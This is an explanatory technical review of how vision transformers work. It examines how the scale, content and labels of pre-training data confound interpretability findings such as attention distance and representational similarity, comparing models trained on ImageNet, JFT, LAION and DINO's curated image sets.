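# Pre-training data scale and interpretability findings on vision transformers

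## Vision transformers, ImageNet and the larger image collections

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes images using the transformer architecture found in language models. It cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that combine information from different squares. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the design at Google in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, and it has changed little since. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *ViT-5* that recent vision-language models such as SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL still use essentially the same layout to process images.

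Much of what researchers know about the internals of vision transformers comes from models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The models now in use were pre-trained (given their first, long training, before any adaptation to a task) on hundreds of millions or billions of images, so findings from the ImageNet models may not hold for them.

### From pixels to a prediction

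A vision transformer with a patch size of 16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A single learned matrix maps each patch to a vector of fixed length, called a patch token. The model places one more token, the CLS token (short for "classification"), in front of these 196. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image at the end came from the patches.

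The tokens do not yet record where each patch came from, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each one, with a separate vector for each slot in the sequence. When training begins, these vectors contain no information about the image's two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. When they left the embeddings out, accuracy in a test with five ImageNet examples per class fell from 64.2% to 61.4%, so the model could still identify the object in most images in this test from an unordered set of patches.

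Each layer then does two things. The first is attention. From every token the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query vector and the softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of 1. Token $i$ receives the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. One such computation, with its own matrices, is an attention head. The Base model runs 12 heads side by side in every layer, on vectors of length 64, and a further matrix merges their outputs. When researchers write that a head "looks at" a region, they mean that its weights $A_{ij}$ are large there.

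The second is a feed-forward layer, which applies the same small two-layer network to each token separately. One patch can therefore influence another only through attention.

Both parts add their output to the token instead of replacing it. Engineers call this a skip connection:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

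LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Because of the additions, a token at any depth is the sum of its starting value and the contributions of all earlier layers, so a researcher can isolate the contribution of a single head. By convention, the classifier takes only the CLS token as input after the last layer. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, pooled the patch tokens instead and got similar accuracy, so some later models have no CLS token.

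Convolutional networks, the older design, are built to combine only neighbouring pixels in their early layers and to treat every location alike. A ViT can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its first layer, and has to learn from examples that neighbours usually matter more. The amount of training data therefore looked important from the start.

In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter is the model size and the number is the side of a patch in pixels. Base (B) has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 86 million parameters. Large (L) has 24 layers, vectors of length 1,024 and 307 million parameters. Huge (H) has 632 million parameters, while Small (S) and Tiny (Ti) have about 22 and 6 million. Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation. A 224-pixel image has 49 patches in a /32 model and 256 in a /14 model.

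### Three training objectives

In supervised training, the model produces a score for each class, and the loss penalises it for assigning low probability to the correct label. Images in Google's JFT collections can have several labels, so Zhai and colleagues treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is computed only from the final image vector, so patch tokens improve only to the extent that they help that vector. Training also does not directly reward the model for learning distinctions that are absent from the label list.

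CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, trains on captions instead of labels. One network turns images into vectors and a second does the same for text. Training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. The captions come with the images from the web, so nobody has to annotate the images. To classify a picture, a user compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picks the closest. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the public LAION collections.

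DINO needs neither labels nor captions. It trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. DINO's successors, *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), add a loss on individual patches, in which the student receives an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's tokens for them. This gives patch tokens their own target, which the usual supervised and CLIP losses do not. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) explains that the smaller public DINOv2 models learned from a larger, finished model of the family instead of a moving-average teacher.

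### The image collections

ImageNet-1k is the 1,000-class subset of the much larger ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k. People labelled the images in both. An algorithm labelled Google's JFT-300M by combining web signals, links between pages and user feedback. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), which introduced the dataset, estimates that about 20% of those labels are wrong. JFT-300M has 18,291 classes, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

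LAION's collections consist of web links and captions, so users have to download the pictures themselves. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the release, of which LAION-2B is the English part. The full set of 5.85 billion pairs contains an estimated 700 million duplicate images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). LAION has since replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion pairs, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. A laboratory that retrains a CLIP model on LAION today will therefore use slightly different data from the older models.

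| Collection | Images | Labels or text | Publicly available | Size as given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 1,000 classes | Yes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21k (22k) | 14 million | About 21,000 classes | Yes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 375 million automatic labels, 18,291 classes | No, internal to Google | *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* |
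| JFT-3B | Nearly 3 billion | Semi-automatic, about 30,000 classes | No, internal to Google | Zhai and colleagues |
| LAION-400M | About 400 million pairs | Web captions | As links | The collection's name only |
| LAION-2B | 2.32 billion pairs | English web captions | As links, since revised | *LAION-5B* |
| LVD-142M (DINOv2) | 142 million | None | No known release | *DINOv2* |
| LVD-1689M (DINOv3) | 1,689 million | None | No known release | Siméoni and colleagues |

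For LVD-142M, Meta's researchers started from existing curated datasets and searched 1.2 billion web images for close matches, using a network trained on ImageNet-22k. For LVD-1689M, they clustered about 17 billion public Instagram images and sampled evenly across the clusters. The selection of images matters at least as much as their number. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on the raw pool and another on their curated mixture, for the same number of steps. On iNaturalist 2021, a test of telling species apart, the model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1% and the one trained on the curated mixture scored 87.0%. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a similar set of 161 million images that a later team had to build for itself, using the DINOv2 procedure to retrieve them from an in-house pool.

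DINOv3 was also pre-trained partly on ImageNet, with one batch in ten drawn from ImageNet-1k alone. Over a million steps of 4,096 images each, that is more than 300 passes over ImageNet-1k, about as many as Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the models they trained only on that dataset. Comparing an "ImageNet model" with DINOv3 therefore shows the effect of adding much more data to ImageNet, not of replacing it.

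### Model size and data, in 2020 and after

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained their models on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, then fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on ImageNet and measured how often its top answer was right. With ImageNet pre-training, the larger ViT-L/16 reached only 76.5%, while the smaller ViT-B/16 reached 77.9%. With ImageNet-21k, the two sizes were about equally accurate. ViT-L led by 1.2 points with 16-pixel patches and trailed by 0.3 with 32-pixel patches. The larger model showed its full benefit only with JFT-300M, where ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% and ViT-B/16 reached 84.2%, almost no improvement on ViT-B/16's result with ImageNet-21k. A second experiment, on random subsets of JFT, gave similar results.

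Some of that last margin came from longer training. The Large model made 14 passes over JFT and the Base model made 7. After 7 passes, the Large model scored 86.3%, still two points ahead of the Base model.

Zhai and colleagues extended the pattern to JFT-3B. They froze each model and fitted a linear classifier on ten ImageNet images per class. ViT-L/16's error rate never fell below 27% with 30 million pre-training images, but reached 19% with larger sets. The Tiny model did equally well whichever set it was pre-trained on. The largest models were still improving between one and three billion images.

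Later training recipes show that ImageNet is large enough to train ViT-Large well, although the first attempt seemed to show the opposite. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) tried 28 combinations of data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) and regularisation (measures against overfitting). On ImageNet-1k, their best Large model fell even further behind Base, but on ImageNet-21k it matched the JFT-300M result from 2020 with about a twentieth of the images.

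In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), larger supervised models outperformed smaller ones on ImageNet-1k, reversing the 2020 result. The paper is mainly about a self-supervised method but needed a supervised baseline, and older recipes often crashed on the Large and Huge models. Its new recipe reached 82.3% accuracy for Base, 82.6% for Large and 83.1% for Huge, but only with a running average of the weights. Without averaging, accuracy fell with model size, as in 2020, from 82.1% for Base to 81.5% for Large and 80.9% for Huge. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) made the advantage of size clear with a recipe that combined three simple augmentations, a different loss, random skipping of layers and training at lower resolution. Its Huge model reached 85.2% on ImageNet-1k alone.

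| Recipe | Pre-training set | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | JFT-300M | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Steiner and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 81.6 | 77.2 |
| Steiner and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* | ImageNet-1k | 82.3 | 82.6 |
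| Touvron and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| Touvron and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 84.2 | 84.9 |

*ImageNet accuracy in percent, 16-pixel patches. The first five rows use 384-pixel images and the others 224-pixel images, so the safe comparison is between Base and Large within a row.*

ViT-Large's poor results on ImageNet were therefore largely due to the training recipe. More data still helps, and Touvron and colleagues' Large model gained two points of ImageNet accuracy from pre-training on ImageNet-21k. More data can also improve performance on other tasks when ImageNet accuracy barely changes. Steiner and colleagues compared 300 passes over ImageNet-1k with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, which required roughly the same computation. The two models performed similarly on ImageNet, but the one trained on the more varied ImageNet-21k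 was clearly better on a suite of 19 other tasks. Equal accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that two models represent images in the same way.

### What counts as an interpretability finding

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as explaining how a transformer turns inputs into outputs by analysing its internal representations and mechanisms. It distinguishes this from testing a model's outputs and from identifying which parts of an input mattered. An interpretability finding in this sense is a claim about how the model gets from pixels to an answer, and the evidence needed to establish such claims varies considerably.

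Some interpretability findings on vision transformers are descriptive. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images to measure the distance between each patch and the patches that each head attends to. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others attended to nearby patches. The distances grew with depth. Researchers can repeat this measurement on other models, but it does not show whether a model needs those heads.

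In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test causal claims about circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that suffice for recognising one class. They ran the model on a picture of, say, a zebra, and on a copy in which software had replaced the animal with plausible background. Then, along every connection outside the candidate circuit, they substituted the signal from the zebra-free copy. If the model still classified the picture as a zebra, the circuit was sufficient. They studied two models, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and an OpenCLIP model.

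Visualisations are pictures for a person to judge. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the heads of ViT-L/16, multiplied the resulting matrices through all the layers, and laid the result over the photograph as a bright region. The region tended to cover the object that decides the class. Such a map gives no number to compare across models, and its persuasiveness depends on which images the researcher prints. (Theirs include a random selection.)

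Interpretability researchers came to study mostly ImageNet models for practical reasons. The weights are easy to get. Steiner and colleagues alone released more than 50,000 ViTs and recommended them for model analysis, though they trained these on ImageNet-21k as well as ImageNet-1k. Outsiders cannot retrain a JFT model because Google keeps the images private. ImageNet's labels also help. Żukowska and colleagues took their zebra-free pictures from an existing set of altered ImageNet images, which exists because every ImageNet photograph is labelled with its main object.

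Compute matters most when a study has to train its own model. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) follows features as they form during training, and uses a ViT-Tiny on ImageNet-1k because it requires little compute. To justify generalising from this model, the paper cites earlier evidence that Tiny and Base models have similar representations by CKA, a similarity score for layers. That evidence covers a change in model size, but doesn't show what effect a thousandfold change in the amount of data would have.

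## What data scale means and what a fair comparison needs

A model trained on a billion images usually differs from an ImageNet model in more than the number of training images. It also tends to be larger and to train for longer, and it often has a different objective. If its attention or features look different, any of these differences could be the reason.

### What grows along with the dataset

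Data scale means the number of distinct images in the pre-training set. It differs from the number of images processed, which counts an image each time the model trains on it. The two numbers differed greatly in the settings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for ViT-B/16 in 2020.

| Pre-training set | Distinct images | Passes | Images processed | Weight decay | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
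| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 300 | 0.39 billion | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 90 | 1.3 billion | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 7 | 2.1 billion | 0.1 | 0 |

*Images processed is the number of distinct images multiplied by the number of passes.*

Between ImageNet-1k and JFT-300M, the number of distinct images rose about 230-fold, and the number processed in training, counting repeats, rose about fivefold. The team also tuned weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random activations during training) to get better results from the smaller sets, so these settings differed too. The tuning was sensible for a paper about accuracy, but makes it harder to tell whether an internal difference between the models comes from the images.

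The variety of the images and labels also changes. ImageNet-21k has 21 times as many classes as ImageNet-1k, and they are more fine-grained. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) note in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that about 77% of ImageNet-21k's classes are end points in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels, compared with 65% for ImageNet-1k. A supervised model trained on ImageNet-21k therefore has a harder task as well as more examples.

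Variety can also grow more slowly than the image count. To build LVD-142M, *DINOv2* typically took the four web images most similar to each image in its larger curated datasets. LVD-142M has about a hundred times as many images as ImageNet-1k, but many of them resemble images already in the curated datasets.

Laboratories tend to use large collections to train large models, since small models gain little from extra images. Larger models also learn more from each image. Zhai and colleagues trained models of several sizes on three billion images and found that ViT-Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to reach the same accuracy with a linear classifier. After fine-tuning, the factor was about 20. Two models of different sizes can therefore be at very different stages of learning after processing the same number of images.

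The training objective also tends to change with the data, because supervised and CLIP models usually learn from different datasets. DINO's objective is the easiest to keep fixed while the data change, because it works on any images.

Augmentation and regularisation can partly substitute for more data. Steiner and colleagues tried 28 combinations of seven augmentation strengths, two regularisation settings and two weight decay values. The augmentations were Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions. With the best settings, models trained on ImageNet-1k were about as accurate as the same models trained on ImageNet-21k without augmentation or regularisation. Good settings thus improved accuracy about as much as using roughly ten times as many images, although both approaches took about the same computation.

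This equivalence concerns accuracy, and it has limits. When two models perform about equally well, Steiner and colleagues still recommend adapting the one trained on more data to a new task, rather than the one trained with more augmentation. Augmentation also teaches a model to ignore whatever the distortions change, so its features may differ from those of an equally accurate model that saw more images. In one test, Steiner and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models on the same ImageNet-21k images, varying only augmentation and regularisation, and then trained a text network to match each finished image model. ImageNet accuracy from text descriptions alone was 54.9% for the model without augmentation or regularisation and 60.6% for the one with the recommended settings.

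### Ten times the images for the same computation

Steiner and colleagues' comparison of 300 passes over ImageNet-1k with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k separates distinct images from images processed. With ImageNet-21k rounded to 13 million images, as in their paper, the totals match:

$$1.3\text{ million} \times 300 = 13\text{ million} \times 30 = 390\text{ million}$$

Of the 19 tasks used besides ImageNet, seven involve natural photographs, four involve specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and eight are "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging distance.

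| Model | ImageNet | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 69.6 → 68.9 | 85.7 → 87.1 | 89.9 → 90.4 | 77.0 → 75.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | 77.5 → 76.0 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 90.3 → 90.3 | 76.1 → 75.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.7 → 80.4 | 87.9 → 90.8 | 90.5 → 90.6 | 76.0 → 78.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.0 → 82.1 | 85.9 → 91.7 | 88.8 → 91.4 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

*Accuracy in percent after fine-tuning, from 300 passes over ImageNet-1k (left of each arrow) to 30 passes over ImageNet-21k (right). ImageNet results use 224-pixel images.*

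On ImageNet, the more varied data slightly hurt the two small models, helped Base a little and Large by eight points. The eight-point gain probably overstates the value of the images, since the gain was only about two points with the later training recipe of Touvron and colleagues. As Steiner and colleagues point out, testing on ImageNet also favors models already trained for 300 passes on ImageNet's own training images.

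They report a significant advantage for ImageNet-21k in all three groups of other tasks, but their detailed results are less uniform. All four sizes improved on natural photographs. Only Large improved clearly on specialised images, and the two smallest models got worse on structured tasks. Base's gain on structured tasks is uncertain, because about two of its 2.7 points come from a single task, judging the camera's elevation in photographs of toys, where scores varied widely from model to model.

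The results on natural photographs also show that the content of the pre-training data matters separately from its quantity. ViT-B/16's accuracy on flower species rose from 96.0% to 99.6%, but its accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell from 94.5% to 94.2%, and the Tiny model's fell from 92.5% to 90.0%. A likely reason is that more than a hundred of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so at equal computation the ImageNet-1k models spent far more of their training on dogs.

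A third run, with 300 passes over ImageNet-21k, shows the effect of training longer on the same images. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.8% for ViT-Ti/16 and from 82.1% to 84.0% for ViT-L/16. The Tiny model therefore gained almost five points from processing ten times as many images, but nothing from having ten times as many distinct images. Someone who compared only the shortest and longest runs would have credited the larger dataset with the whole improvement.

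The comparison has one flaw, which is that the reported ImageNet-1k models probably trained with stronger augmentation than the reported ImageNet-21k models. For each model and dataset, Steiner and colleagues reported the configuration with the best validation accuracy on the pre-training data. Every form of augmentation and regularisation helped on ImageNet-1k, but with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, almost all of them hurt every model except the largest. The difference matters little to someone choosing a model to use, but anyone studying the models' features would have to check the training settings first.

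### JFT-300M against JFT-3B

More distinct images also mean less repetition, which may help by giving the model less chance to memorise individual images. Zhai and colleagues tested this by replacing JFT-300M with JFT-3B while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. They measured the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 throughout training. Both models did better with JFT-3B, by about one point after fine-tuning, and the advantage appeared before training had completed one pass over JFT-300M.

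At that stage neither run had repeated an image, so reduced repetition cannot be the whole cause. The result also rules out the possibility that JFT-3B is just a larger sample of the same kind of pictures with the same kind of labels. When the JFT-300M model was halfway through its first pass, both models had seen about 150 million different images, so they should have been equally good if the datasets differed only in size.

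The early advantage must therefore come from what is in JFT-3B. It has many more classes than JFT-300M, and its labels come from a different process. Zhai and colleagues do not say which difference mattered. But ViT-B/32 gained about as much here as ViT-L/16, although it did not benefit from more images in their other experiments. Better content or labels would explain this more easily than more images would.

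### Three research designs

The best evidence about the effect of data quantity comes from training the same model on nested subsets of one collection, such as 3%, 10% and 100%. A random subset has roughly the same mix of content and the same labelling process as the whole, although rare subjects will be missing from a small one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models with identical settings on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the full set. ViT-B/32 did much worse than a comparable convolutional network on 9 million images and better on 90 million or more. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used subsets of JFT-300M in the same way to compare what each layer represents.

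Even this design requires a choice about training length. If the models make equal numbers of passes through their data, the one trained on the small subset gets less training, but if they train for equal numbers of steps, it sees each image more often. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the best result from each run, so their models may have processed different numbers of images. Regularisation also requires a choice, because no single setting is best for both 9 million and 300 million images. Using the same setting puts one run at a disadvantage, while tuning it for each run adds another difference between them.

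The JFT subsets also leave out the sizes that matter most for older interpretability work. The smallest was still about seven times as large as ImageNet-1k. Zhai and colleagues covered the lower range with one to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k. They found that the ImageNet error $E$ followed the same kind of curve as in their larger experiments,

$$E = a(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $c$ is the error that remains however much compute is available, and $d$ reflects the fact that even a trivial guess is sometimes right. That is some reassurance that nothing abrupt happens to accuracy between ImageNet-1k and JFT. It says nothing direct about attention or features.

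Training one recipe on two different collections gives weaker evidence because it can show that the change in data affected the result, but not whether the number of images, their content or their labels was responsible. The ImageNet-21k and JFT-3B experiments have this limitation, as does the DINOv3 comparison of raw and curated images, in which the larger pool produced the worse model.

Comparisons of downloaded models are the most common evidence about data because they need no training, but they are also the weakest. Ciernik and colleagues collected 64 vision models and sorted them by objective, data, architecture and size. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. Only image-text models (CLIP and its relatives) were trained on billions of images, and none of them were trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. Statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of the objective from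 that of the data when the necessary combinations don't exist. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the objective has more influence than the training data on the property they measured, and they warn that the two are confounded.

Downloaded models are more useful for showing that a property is common. If the property appears in supervised, CLIP and DINO models of several sizes, trained on one million to two billion images, then none of those differences removes it. A difference between two downloaded models only suggests a hypothesis, which someone has to test by training models.

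All three designs need to account for chance, because two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights also differ internally. Ciernik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such pairs become more alike as networks get wider. A similarity score between an ImageNet model and a JFT model is therefore hard to interpret without the score for two runs on the same data at the same model size.

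### DINO and DINOv2

DINO (2021) and DINOv2 (2023) look like a natural pair for studying data scale. They share a name, a laboratory and a basic method, and DINO learned from ImageNet-1k while DINOv2 learned from 142 million images. But a good deal more changed between them:

- The loss on whole images gained a companion loss on hidden patches, with its own output network.
- Sinkhorn-Knopp normalisation, which balances the teacher's outputs across a batch, replaced a simpler centring step.
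- A further term in the loss, called KoLeo, pushes the vectors of different images in a batch apart.
- Training ended with a short phase at 518 × 518 pixels, to help with small objects.
- The largest model grew from ViT-Base to a model with 1.1 billion parameters.
- The smaller models learned from that largest model.
- Patches became 14 pixels wide instead of 16 or 8.
- Faster code allowed longer training and larger batches, and random skipping of layers, a form of regularisation, reached a rate of 40%.

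Comparing models of equal size does not isolate the effect of data scale. A DINOv2 ViT-Base has about as many parameters as a DINO ViT-Base, but it was distilled from a network more than ten times its size. So when researchers found artifacts in DINOv2's patch tokens that the original DINO lacks, the larger dataset was only one of many possible causes. To test whether it was responsible, they would have to train a model with the DINOv2 recipe on ImageNet-1k, or with the DINO recipe on LVD-142M, and look for the artifacts again.

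### Three senses in which a finding can generalise

Suppose a study reports that, in a model trained on ImageNet, some attention heads in the lowest layer attend to the whole image. Asking whether this finding holds for a model trained on a billion images could mean three things.

In the narrowest sense, a finding carries over if the same measurement gives the same result, for example if attention distances in the larger model have a similar spread. This is easy to check, and most of the available evidence is of this kind.

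Matching measurements do not establish the stronger claim that the same mechanism produces the result in both models. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of highly accurate models that represented the images quite differently, so models can give similar answers through different computations. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, accurate models tended to represent the images similarly. To show that two models share a mechanism, researchers have to intervene in both, for example by removing the heads in question and comparing what each model can no longer do.

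Carrying over may also mean that the interpretability method works on both models. Żukowska and colleagues applied the same circuit search to an ImageNet model and an OpenCLIP model. Such a search can succeed on both even if the circuits it finds have little in common. A method can also fail on a model whose mechanism hasn't changed, for instance if noise in the attention maps hides a pattern. Practitioners may care most about this sense because they need tools that work on the model they use.

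### Training images and analysis images

Researchers also choose which images to feed a trained model, and these may differ from the images it was trained on. Most studies use ImageNet photographs. An ImageNet model was trained on images just like these, while a CLIP model was trained on a much broader mixture. A difference between the two models could therefore depend on the choice of test images.

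Raghu and colleagues checked for this in their study, which mostly concerns models trained on JFT-300M. They saw "no meaningful difference" between the representations of ImageNet and JFT images, so they used unseen JFT images for some analyses and ImageNet validation images for others, including measuring attention distance. The check is reassuring but narrow, because they report it in one appendix sentence without figures and both datasets consist largely of everyday photographs.

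Ciernik and colleagues tested a much wider range of images, using 23 image sets that included ImageNet, flowers, aircraft, satellite pictures and medical scans. For each set, they calculated the CKA similarity of every pair among their 64 models, giving 2,016 scores. For two image sets $A$ and $B$ with score lists $s_A$ and $s_B$, the correlation $\rho(s_A, s_B)$ shows whether the model pairs that are most alike on $A$ are also most alike on $B$. This correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of image sets, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

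The ranking of model pairs by similarity thus carries over fairly well from one image set to another, but the scores do not. A group of mostly supervised models looked very similar on pet photographs and much less similar on ImageNet. Results on aircraft and medical images agreed poorly with those on almost every other image set. A report that two models have a similarity of 0.6 therefore needs to name the image set.

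Agreement also depended on the kind of model. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised and image-text models. Unfortunately, comparing a supervised ImageNet model with CLIP is one of the most common ways to study data scale. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models both learn category-specific features that transfer badly to images without those categories. They also allow that the layers they took from self-supervised models may simply be further from the final task.

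The choice of similarity measure can reverse an apparent effect of the training data. With the standard version of CKA, which reflects the overall arrangement of the images, models trained on ImageNet-1k gave more consistent results across image sets than models trained on ImageNet-21k. With a version that emphasises each image's closest neighbours, the ImageNet-21k models were more consistent. The paper attributes this to the finer classes of ImageNet-21k, which require a model to distinguish images that look nearly alike.

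Ciernik and colleagues included one matched comparison of training data. They took four convolutional architectures that had weights available from training on both ImageNet-1k and Places365, a collection of scenes. The Places365 models gave more consistent similarities across the 23 image sets, so the subject matter of the training images had an effect when the objective and architecture were held fixed. The comparison has only four networks per training set and no vision transformers, and it tests the content of the training data more than its scale.

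## Whether early layers learn to attend locally

In 2021 Raghu and colleagues reported that large vision transformers trained on JFT-300M have attention heads in their first few layers that read mainly from nearby patches, and that the same architectures lack such heads when trained only on ImageNet. This is one of the best-known claims about data scale and the internals of vision transformers, and other papers soon repeated it in broader forms. *Hybrid BYOL-ViT* (2021) presents it as proven that the first layers can attend only over large distances when the dataset is relatively small. That version is too broad, because several models trained only on ImageNet have local heads in their first or second layer.

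### Mean attention distance

Researchers call a head local or global according to its mean attention distance. For one head and one image with $N$ patches, it is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them in pixels. The result is then averaged over many images. Suppose a patch gives a weight of 0.7 to itself, 0.2 to a patch 16 pixels away and 0.1 to a patch 160 pixels away. Its distance is

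$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 16 + 0.1 \times 160 = 19.2 \text{ pixels}$$

For comparison, a head that weighted every patch of a 224-pixel image equally would score a little under 120 pixels.

In this example, the distant patch has a tenth of the weight but contributes 16 of the 19.2 pixels. A head that split its weight evenly between each patch's side and diagonal neighbours would score 19.3 pixels with no long-range attention. An average over a whole layer loses even more detail, since one very local head among eleven global ones barely changes it.

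The CLS token has no position in the image, so researchers leave it out when they calculate attention distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. The public code for *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) skips this step, so a head that gives half its weight to the CLS token gets half the distance it would get with rescaling. Simon Kornblith, a co-author of the 2021 study, helped Gosthipaty and Paul with this code, so the original measurements may also lack the rescaling.

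Attention distance measures only how far a head attends. It leaves out the skip connection, which carries each token's earlier content past the head. Raghu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each part of the image influences a token. Even in later layers, where attention is global, a token depended most on its own patch.

### The JFT and ImageNet models of 2021

Raghu and colleagues averaged attention distances over 5,000 images and sorted the heads in the two lowest and two highest layers by distance. In ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 trained on JFT-300M, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, while every head in the highest layers was global. When the same architectures were trained only on ImageNet, the lowest layers had no local heads.

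Raghu and colleagues also tested whether local and global heads compute different things. They took groups of heads from the first layer, ranging from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with the early layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. CKA similarity fell steadily as attention distance rose, so the local heads produce the features most like those of early convolutions. They call this an interventional test, but they only selected outputs and did not change the model's computation, so it doesn't show that the model needs its local heads.

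Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that highly local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, where a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does. This is indirect evidence for their suggestion that local heads may do a similar job to early convolutional layers. If so, a model without local heads isn't necessarily defective, since another component may already have combined neighbouring pixels.

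In an appendix figure, ViT-B/32 had local attention heads in its lowest layers whether it was trained on JFT or on ImageNet alone, which complicates the comparison between the two datasets.

### From missing heads to a role for data

The argument from these measurements has four steps:

1. Large models trained only on ImageNet lack local heads in their lowest layers.
2. These models are also much less accurate than the JFT models.
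3. The larger dataset therefore teaches early layers to attend locally.
4. Local attention in early layers therefore helps accuracy.

Raghu and colleagues put the last step cautiously, writing that local features "may be important for strong performance".

The missing local heads were observed in two large supervised architectures, which generalised poorly when trained on ImageNet with the methods of the time. Later training recipes made ViT-Large far more accurate on the same images, so the missing heads may be due more to poor training of large models than to ImageNet itself.

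It is harder to conclude that the amount of data made the difference, because JFT-300M and ImageNet also differ in content and labels, and the models trained on them in 2020 used different settings. Raghu and colleagues trained models on subsets of JFT for another analysis, but reported attention distances only for the full collection and ImageNet. ViT-B/32 also shows that 1.3 million images can be enough for a smaller model to learn to attend locally.

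ViT-B/32 has larger patches than ViT-L/16 as well as fewer parameters, but the available evidence suggests that patch size doesn't explain its local heads. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) compared a transformer whose tokens were single pixels with one that used 2 × 2 patches, and the single-pixel model's early layers attended more locally. If smaller patches encourage local attention at ordinary patch sizes too, ViT-L/16 should have been more local than ViT-B/32.

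The link between local heads and accuracy is a correlation, and ViT-B/32 does not fit it neatly. Raghu and colleagues describe ViT-B/32 as performing similarly with and without JFT, which would fit the idea that models with local heads do well. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 73.4% with ImageNet alone and 80.7% with JFT. That gap of seven points is smaller than ViT-L/16's gap of nearly eleven, but too large to call the performance similar. If the 2021 models were as accurate as those of 2020, the ImageNet-only ViT-B/32, which had local heads, was about three points less accurate than the ImageNet-only ViT-L/16, which lacked them.

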